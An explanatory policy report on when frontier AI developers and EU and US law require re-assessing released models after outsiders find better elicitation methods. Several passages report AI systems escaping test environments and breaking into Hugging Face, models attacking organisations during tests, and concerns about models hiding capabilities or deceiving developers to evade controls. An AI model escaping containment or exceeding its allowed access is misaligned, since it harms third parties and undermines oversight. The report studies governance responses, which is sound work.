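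The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. If they went ahead with deployment, they shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold and move it to a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level 3). While it prepared those safeguards, it could block some responses, switch to a weaker model for one subject or make its monitoring more sensitive. If none of this was enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, which it expected to do only rarely.

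These rules did little to address hacking. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber operations were on a separate list of abilities that needed further study, with tests before or after deployment but no threshold. That version was in force when the group called GTG-1002 ran its attacks through Claude Code. The Responsible Scaling Officer could have ordered a new assessment of the model but would have had no cyber threshold to compare the result with. This may help explain why Anthropic's public account of its response was about safeguards.

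### Testing less often and more thoroughly

The first version of the policy set the interval at three months. Anthropic doubled it to six months because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. This reasoning has some merit, because frequent tests would miss an elicitation gain if the methods stayed the same, and testers need time to collect new methods and try them out.

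In a self-review from October 2024, on a page about the policy that Anthropic (2026) has kept up to date, the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, in which the tester keeps the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in writing. Both were well known by then. Anthropic believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began tracking such gaps systematically. It had also finished its latest evaluations three days late, saying that the extra time had gone into better elicitation.

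The first version of Anthropic's policy had also included a fixed safety margin of sixfold effective compute. Anthropic conceded that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It dropped the number in version 2.0, arguing that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine with confidence how large the buffer should be.

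The sixfold figure was probably too small to leave much room for elicitation. If the next test comes after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for measurement error and every new method that users find in the meantime. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed give a larger gain than that on their own. But when Anthropic removed the number, outsiders lost something they could check. Anthropic replaced it with the informal forecasts and a requirement to match the effort of likely attackers.

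### Scheduled Risk Reports since 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops both the fourfold condition and the six-month one, and instead commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than any in the latest report. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Both triggers depend on how one model compares with others, so neither applies when someone finds a much better way to use last year's model.

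Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the same two triggers, slightly reworded, and calls the extra publications "off-cycle updates". Anthropic changed several thresholds and review procedures between February and July, but it did not add a trigger for elicitation findings from outsiders.

Anthropic can take into account in a Risk Report that outsiders have found ways to get more out of a released model. For each model covered, it promises to document its evaluations and, as appropriate, other evidence it considered. But it doesn't promise to run new tests on a model it has already tested, and it expects to analyse similar models together. A report could therefore cover a two-year-old model by repeating the results from its release.

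A finding could also wait up to about seven months to appear in a report. Under version 3.4, each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after publication. Anthropic may include more recent information but doesn't guarantee that it will be complete, so a finding made the day after that date may have to wait for the next report. The longest wait under the old clause was about the same, counting a month for the tests, but it ended in a comprehensive assessment.

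Under the new policy, if Anthropic starts using certain higher-risk models internally between two reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still appears reasonable given any noteworthy new information. The policy has no such requirement for public releases. Adding one would bring it close to a re-evaluation trigger, because Anthropic would have to consider in every report whether a new scaffold had undermined its reasons for an earlier release.

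Anthropic has prepared better for jailbreaks than for improved scaffolds. Jailbreaks get a model past its safeguards, and Anthropic's plans for them include repeated attacks by its own testers, payments to outsiders who report a flaw, and threat intelligence. A better scaffold, which is the software built around a model, can make the model more capable without breaking any safeguard. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy has no similar arrangement for people who discover a better scaffold.

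The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve each assessment and decide how to respond. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks other developers impose. The policy no longer includes the sequence that led from interim restrictions to withdrawal, and several of Anthropic's commitments to delay development or deployment apply only if competitors are well behind or have strong safeguards. Anthropic has also set public goals for improving its safeguards, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, points out that the company describes these as "no hard commitments".

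### A second opinion from METR

The new policy also brought in outside reviewers, who can see material that the public can't. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the company's August report. METR had received a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

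METR's doubt gave outsiders a reason to think that Anthropic had placed existing models on the wrong side of a threshold, as a convincing elicitation result would, though it did not involve a new scaffold. It came sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. Under version 3.4, reviewers must state any disagreement with a report's key claims, but Anthropic has no set procedure for dealing with one.

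Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic was evidently willing to treat a threshold as met based on a forecast. It could apply the same reasoning to a released model by counting the gains it expects from better elicitation before anyone has demonstrated them.

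In an earlier filing, Anthropic had acknowledged that it did not always notice a significant acceleration in model development immediately, and that it might again fail to notice one in time. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the company was considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. Given what the filing acknowledged, Anthropic can certainly also be slow to notice changes that happen outside its own laboratories.

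On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These measures may give testers more time to find a model's abilities before its release, but they don't affect models that people are already using.

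### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to the device rules described in the previous section. It applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards, which can include changes that leave the model's weights the same. OpenAI's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. The framework calls for a new evaluation after such a change if the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies.

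A major update to Codex, the tool behind GPT-5.5's one full success on ExploitBench, might qualify. Naptime would not have qualified, because Google's researchers built it and OpenAI deployed nothing new. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, was broader. It called for evaluations during and after training, including after every doubling of effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough, and a striking new scaffold could arguably have counted as such a breakthrough.

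OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. Cybersecurity is one of the areas with a threshold, so a new hacking result could at least be compared with that threshold. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so these provisions may change.

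Google DeepMind started with a fixed schedule and later dropped it. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with a promise to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. Under the September 2025 version, further assessment after release depends on whether later versions of a model have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A scaffold built by an outsider does not meet this condition, because it does not create a new version of the model.

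Google DeepMind allows for some outside progress when it tests models. It tries to give them suitable scaffolding, so that the results also reflect systems other people are likely to build. It also sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, its name for a capability threshold. The gap should be wide enough that a model below the alert threshold in one round of testing won't reach the critical level before the next round. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company writes a response plan covering security and deployment, and internal governance bodies review it.

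| Policy | What starts another assessment | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, six months of new elicitation methods, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stricter safeguards unless Anthropic can show the model is far enough below the threshold; withdrawal as a last resort |
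| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | A report every three to six months, a significantly more capable public model, or a riskier internal one | The same two, in some cases with the board and the Trust | A published analysis; the policy leaves further steps open |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or updated deployment, including significant changes around an existing model | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Sufficient safeguards before deployment at the High threshold |
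| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Internal governance bodies | A response plan for security and deployment |

Only the first row includes a trigger that could apply to an unchanged model just because other people had found better ways to use it. Anthropic has removed that trigger.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published a study that rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The frameworks scored badly, with totals ranging from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 percent. One criterion covered how a company allows for post-training enhancements when it assesses a model, but the totals also reflect many unrelated matters, so a low total is weak evidence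 that a company handles enhancements badly. Anthropic's six-month clause was still in force when the study appeared.

### Whether a safety margin is enough

A developer has little need for a rule about outside findings if its safety margin is wide enough that they would not change its risk assessment. According to one Anthropic employee, for example, the testers in an early assessment significantly under-elicited the model, but it was so far from the thresholds that better testing would not have changed the conclusion.

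In ExploitBench, the best alternative harness added only one success at full code execution for the public models. A developer whose threshold was, say, success on half the bugs could have missed that gain and still been right to release the model. A safety margin below the threshold also works when nobody notices that outsiders have found a way to get more out of the model, while a re-evaluation trigger doesn't. The margin matters even more for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall.

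Poor elicitation makes the margin look wider than it is. Suppose OpenAI had set a threshold of 0.50 on Meta's buffer overflow tasks. With its published score of 0.05, GPT-4 Turbo would have appeared to have a comfortable margin of 0.45. With Naptime and repeated runs it scored 1.00, which is 0.50 above the threshold. A developer that knows it has under-elicited a model can't use the low score as proof that the model is far below the threshold. It needs other evidence, such as the model failing at the separate steps of a dangerous task even with good tools and plenty of attempts. The employee may well have had such evidence in mind, since early models were weak in many ways that no scaffold has since overcome.

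Google DeepMind was less confident about margins in 2025. It warned that a technique discovered later may reveal that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. It also admitted that testers have no clear point to stop looking for better elicitation methods. Wei and colleagues' recommendation to continue until the score stops rising only partly solves this. A score can level off with one method and rise again with the next, as GPT-4 Turbo's did on the memory corruption tasks when Naptime replaced the old prompt.

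The argument that a model is too far below a threshold for errors to matter also gets weaker as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its policy's first threshold for automated AI research. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not have to rely on those judgements alone. By August 2026, Anthropic could no longer say, as in the early assessment, that a large mistake would make no difference. Its report that month listed among the limitations of its analysis that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

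A developer in this position can apply the safeguards for a threshold before it is sure that the model has crossed it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to do this whenever it could not show that a model was safely below the threshold. A later elicitation gain then matters less because the relevant safeguards are already in place. The developer still has to check whether the model might now reach the next threshold, and whether the safeguards are strong enough for what it can now do.

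Margins and repeat tests can also make up for each other's weaknesses. A margin protects the public during the months before a developer learns of a new method, while a repeat test shows how much of the margin is left. EU rules call for a safety margin, and some researchers have proposed repeat assessments every three months, the interval Anthropic abandoned in 2024. If a model stays in use for two years and nobody tests it again, its developer needs a margin wide enough to cover two years of new methods from outsiders. If the developer tests it every three months with the best methods published by then, the margin has to cover only the methods that appear before the next test and while the developer acts on the result.

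## What European and US law requires after release

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a European code that covers what their own policies leave out. The code can oblige a developer to redo its risk assessment when an outsider discovers something about an unchanged model. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the code on 10 July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" because they could do serious damage across the EU. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the developer's duties in numbered measures.

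A hypothetical case shows how the measures fit together. A developer tests its model on 40 software flaws and sets its capability threshold at 20 successful attacks. The model succeeds on 8. The developer adds 2 for measurement error and 6 for later gains from better elicitation. The total of 16 is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model. Three months later, a university team publishes a scaffold that enables the same model to succeed on 17 flaws. Adding 2 for measurement error gives 19, one short of the threshold.

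### What the developer writes down before release

Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be above the one the model has reached. The developer also has to keep a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation in the tests, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Together, these three factors correspond to e and g in the release claim m + e + g < T.

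Samwald and colleagues give no minimum margin. The measure doesn't rule out an allowance of 2 for later gains instead of 6, though the developer would have had to justify it. Because the measure refers to past accuracy, an outside finding can also affect later releases. A developer whose allowance of 6 turned out to be 3 too small has a reason to allow more for its next model.

The developer explains all this in a Model Report, which under Measure 7.2 must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example, the developer could write that the justification fails if anyone gets the model to succeed on more than 14 flaws, the 8 it measured plus a margin of 6. That would be a true re-evaluation trigger, a measurement fixed in advance that obliges the developer to test again. But the developer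 could also name a vaguer condition, such as "a major advance in agent software," and argue later about what counts as major.

The developer gives the full report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The public gets at most a summary that describes the results in general terms. The university team would therefore probably not know that its result of 17 had exceeded a limit of 14.

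### How the finding reaches the developer

Measure 1.2 requires quick tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing these points on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute or affordances, which include the tools a model can use. A trigger based on how many tokens customers use would catch the kind of gain that AISI found in long runs, but one based only on the developer's own limit per run could miss a customer who links many runs together.

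These quick tests don't have to meet the Code's full standard for elicitation, so they may miss a new scaffold. Post-market monitoring, which Measure 3.5 requires, is more likely to find it. The developer must gather information about the model's risks after release, partly to find out whether the Model Report needs an update. Suggested methods include payments for reported flaws, public leaderboards, support for independent research, and watching software repositories and forums. The developer must consider these methods but doesn't have to use all of them. A developer that watches software repositories will probably find the university's scaffold quickly, but one that relies on customer feedback may not. However the developer learns of a problem, Measure 1.2 requires it to respond by testing more widely or deeply, or by carrying out a full assessment.

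The developer also has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards matters for elicitation because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

Evaluators get some protection when they publish. The developer may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, as long as they follow its disclosure procedure and meet a few other conditions, such as not using their findings to threaten anyone. The procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after the developer learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Publishing a scaffold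 that makes a model much better at hacking could easily be such a case, and the measure sets no outer limit on the delay. A team that worked through an ordinary customer account may not have this protection.

### When the finding reopens the assessment

Measure 7.6 matters most for the university's result. The developer has to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for the release. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

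1. One of the conditions listed in advance has come true.
2. The model's capabilities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
3. The model's use, or the systems people build it into, have changed materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments materially undermine the validity of the earlier tests, materially improve evaluation methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

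The fifth ground fits an elicitation finding best, and it can apply even if the model hasn't changed. Naptime would have been a strong candidate for this ground, because it gave testers a better method and showed that results from Meta's prompt were a poor measure of what GPT-4 Turbo could do.

The text gives little support to a developer who argues that the second ground never applies to unchanged weights. The Code's glossary counts a model with different tools as a different version of the same model, and Measure 7.6 sets a special deadline for updates that follow "a deliberate change". The deadline would not need that qualification if every update followed a developer's decision.

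"Materially" is harder to define, because Samwald and colleagues attach no number to it. In the example, the developer's justification relied on later gains of no more than 6, and the real gain was 9, so an update seems due, even though the developer could point out that 17 is still below 20. If the university team had reached only 12, the gain would have been within the allowance and the original justification would have held.

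The developer has to complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it. If the developer deliberately changes the model, for example by adding a tool that makes it materially more capable, it must finish the update before offering the changed model to anyone. If an outsider adds the same tool, the model can stay on sale while the developer completes the update, unless the developer decides that the risk is no longer acceptable.

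### The gap in the six-month rule

Measure 7.6 also requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The developer may skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, or if the developer plans to release a more capable model within a month.

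The last exception could make the schedule much less useful for outside findings. A developer that hasn't modified its model will be inclined to say that nothing has changed, although it can't know this without testing the model with current methods. If the developer has already received a convincing finding, the exception makes little difference, because the general duty to update still applies. A series of small improvements is harder to handle, because none of them alone is large enough to undermine the justification. Anthropic's old six-month clause would have led to a new assessment in that case.

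The schedule also stops covering a model once it is no longer among its developer's most capable. People may use it for years afterwards, but only the general duty and the developer's own trigger points can then lead to new tests.

An outside finding about an old model can also affect newer ones. A developer may skip parts of the process for a model that does no better on light-weight benchmarks than a "safe reference model" and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. Models already on the market when the Commission published the Code can serve as references without a full assessment under it. But a model can no longer serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped steps for every model that depended on the old one.

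### What the new tests have to include

When an update is due, the developer has to repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse parts that still hold. Appendix 3 requires developers to test with "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation, adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning to reduce the risk of under-elicitation. Once the university has published its scaffold, a developer would find it hard to justify leaving it out of the tests.

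The developer also has to match the elicitation skills of the attackers it is worried about, and the scaffolds and tools it expects people to use. These include any already used with similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. So a scaffold published for one company's model can become part of another company's tests. The developer still has to run the test, because what helps one model may not help another, as Lee and Brumley found.

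Samwald and colleagues don't say how much money or skill testers should assume when imitating an attacker. In the same chapter, when discussing how to protect a model's weights from theft, they describe a group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Wei and colleagues improved an agent for less than $36, so testers imitating such a group of professionals would have to try much more. But a developer could reasonably choose different attackers for different risks.

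Proper tests take time. Appendix 3 describes at least 20 business days, about four weeks, as appropriate for most kinds of evaluation. The developer must also give its testers enough computing for long, parallel and repeated runs, and involve qualified outside evaluators unless it can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A "reasonable amount of time" for an update is therefore unlikely to be less than about a month. These are the main time limits:

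| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Delaying an evaluator's publication | 30 business days, longer in exceptional cases |
| Running most kinds of evaluation | At least 20 business days |
| Updating the report after an outside finding | A reasonable amount of time |
| Updating the report after a deliberate change | Before the change reaches the market |
| Giving the AI Office the updated report | 5 business days after internal approval |
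| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days after the developer learns of the model's involvement |

The last row belongs to a separate duty to report serious incidents, which would probably apply to a campaign like the one run through Claude Code but not to a benchmark result.

Suppose the developer's testers refine the university's scaffold and the model succeeds on 18 flaws. The allowance for error raises that to 20, so the developer can no longer place the model below the threshold. It must then apply the safeguards it planned for that level and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it can't, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risk again. The same duty applies if the developer can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, which was arguably already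 true at 17.

### A voluntary code backed by a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI as well as the three already mentioned. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Most signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers. The chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have one, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

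Companies that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the AI Act. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their most advanced models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It doesn't contain the Code's detailed rules on updates or its 30-day limit, so a non-signatory can propose another way to comply. Signing is not a complete defence, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must take a company's commitments under such codes into account when it sets a fine.

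Commission officials may read the Act's own duties broadly. In a November 2026 interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described outside testing and monitoring after release as obligations under the Act itself. Article 55 does not explicitly mention either. If the Commission took that view in a formal case, not signing the Code of Practice would give a company like Meta less freedom than it appears to.

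The Commission can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for those already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The 2027 date applies to GPT-4 Turbo and the other models Glazunov and Brand tested.

### Whether the builder of a scaffold takes over the duties

The university team in the example would not become responsible for the model. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another party's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A scaffold involves no training, and even fine-tuning typically falls far below that threshold.

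If the team sold its scaffold with the model as one product, it could become the provider of an AI system. The Act treats systems separately from models, and a system provider's duties depend largely on the system's purpose. Article 43(4), for instance, concerns changes to high-risk systems. National authorities would generally supervise such a product, while the AI Office supervises the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

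The original developer therefore keeps the duty to reassess the model. That makes sense, because the developer has the safety records, the version without safeguards and, for a hosted model, the means to restrict access. But it also means the people who know most about the new capability have no duty under these rules to tell the developer about it.

### What the Commission can do itself

The Commission can act without waiting for the developer. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A convincing elicitation finding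 could therefore be enough, even if the model hasn't changed.

The AI Office can then evaluate the model under *Article 92*, either to check the company's compliance when the information it has supplied is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The European Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. In the invented case, these experts could run the university's scaffold and try to improve it.

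They could also get much better access than the university had. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Otherwise, the company could see which weaknesses the Commission was looking for and prepare its answers. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

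Under Article 93, if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the company reduce the risk. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101* (2024), a company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

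In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. A developer's failure to reassess its model after learning about a better scaffold might be such evidence, but the existence of the scaffold alone is not.

The implementing regulation also explicitly allows reopening. If the Commission has closed proceedings against a company without a fine, it may reopen them after "a significant change to the systemic risks" of the model. An elicitation gain could cause such a change even if the weights stay the same. The Commission does not have to reopen proceedings, though, and the rule does not apply if it never opened any.

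Someone at the Commission also has to notice the finding. When the chairs and vice-chairs finished the safety chapter in July 2025, they warned that at the AI Office it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a foresight unit and a 100-person safety unit. The office has since gained the scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

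### The first uses of these powers

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. These topics include two of the duties that matter most for elicitation findings. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* describes such requests as a step before any formal investigation.

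The Commission faced a more urgent problem that summer after OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's models attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

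In the autumn the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the scientific panel helped write these questions, which covered what the companies had changed in their risk assessments because of the incidents. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. If the Commission can miss break-ins that companies must report, it can more easily miss a new scaffold that nobody has to report.

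In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a qualified alert, an evaluation under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93.

These cases may be a poor guide to how the Commission would treat an elicitation finding. The incidents happened during the companies' own tests, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg mentions the Act's exemptions for research. A company would find it harder to dispute the Act's coverage of a model it was already selling in Europe. But the incidents involved real break-ins, and a benchmark score would give the Commission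 a much weaker reason to act quickly.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has no counterpart to Measure 7.6. A developer covered by the law must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In the invented case, the developer has done neither, so it owes no new report. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A better benchmark score does not count as an incident, because every incident the law defines involves either actual harm or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

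California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe what would trigger an update and how the developer determines that it has substantially modified a model. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for not following its own framework, so a company that included something like Anthropic's old six-month clause would be legally bound by it. But the law doesn't require such a clause, and companies may prefer to leave out promises that the state could enforce.

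An outside finding could also affect what a developer may say. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's models, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that kept citing its old score of 8 after confirming the university's 17 might lose that exception. It could avoid the problem by no longer citing the score, and would not have to retest the model.

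New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A higher score from an unchanged model would probably not count as an incident under the act either.

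## Proposed triggers and ways of learning of new findings

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have not specified how much an unchanged model's score must rise before its developer has to reassess it. Researchers have proposed more definite rules, some based on a schedule and some on a measurement. These rules work only if someone notices the new method and tells someone who can act on it, so several proposals cover how outsiders' findings reach the developer.

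### Repeat tests on a schedule

The simplest proposal is to repeat the risk assessment of released models at regular intervals. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests a lightweight repeat, for example every three months, that covers any enhancement techniques that have appeared since the last assessment. To learn of these techniques, developers would track publications and watch what customers build on their models. If a repeat assessment moved a model into a different risk category, the developer would promptly change the model's safeguards. The developer would also need the legal and technical ability to roll the model back at short notice, which is a reason not to publish a model's weights until doing so seems safe.

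The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 97 percent agreed that AI laboratories should keep testing models for dangerous abilities after release, taking new information into account.

The meaning of "lightweight" is less clear. A repeat assessment that incorporates new methods takes a long time. Palisade Research spent about five weeks, over a third of a quarter, improving its agent for a single set of hacking exercises. Anthropic dropped its own three-month interval partly for this reason.

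Anderljung and colleagues also proposed a watch period for models whose assessment found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, for instance about what someone could do by building the model into a larger system. The developer would limit who could receive the weights and monitor closely for new techniques. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the developer could treat the model as safe. But a lack of new findings is good evidence of safety only if capable people were trying to get more out of the model during that time. Researchers may have moved on to a newer model, so the developer would need some record of how much effort outsiders had made.

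Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why one round of tests isn't enough. In a release test, the developer's testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, and the result is informative if the testers are at least as capable as those people. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably more capable than the lone terrorists who might use a model, but no team can match "the entirety of the ML research community", which will keep inventing elicitation methods for as long as the model is in use.

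Redwood Research proposes dividing the time after a model's release into intervals. Within each interval, the developer treats the methods available to users as fixed. It forecasts how much they will improve and reruns its tests as scaffolds and training methods advance. Testers don't have to invent every improvement themselves, because they can read about better scaffolds once they are published. That keeps them level with lone attackers who rely on published work, but not with a group that builds its own framework and keeps it private, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. The approach also assumes that the model stays on the developer's servers, so it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

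### Triggers for changed systems and for broken claims

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) proposed triggers based on measurements instead of dates. They were concerned about providers that change a model, or the software around it, without saying so. For example, DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. Regulators usually call for action after a "material" or "substantial" change, and Abraham and Bucknall would replace those words with three kinds of trigger. The last column of the table covers a case they did not write the triggers for, in which an outsider finds a better method and the provider has changed nothing.

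| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider then does | After an outside discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A change moves benchmark results beyond a set amount, significantly alters what the system refuses, or introduces a dangerous ability it lacked | Repeats the full evaluation | Applies only if a new method counts as a change |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set amount | Updates the documentation | Stays silent, because the same prompts get the same kind of answers |
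| Component | The provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a safety filter, the available tools or the computing budget | Logs and discloses the change within a fixed period | Stays silent, because no part has changed |

Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. Extending the capability trigger to outside discoveries would take a small change of wording. It now refers to a change that produces a shift in capability, and would instead refer to a change or finding that reveals one. The drift trigger could then help explain why an outsider's score has risen. If the fixed prompts still get the same answers, a better method is a more likely cause than an unannounced update. The matching answers wouldn't prove this, since short prompts may miss a change that matters only in long runs with tools.

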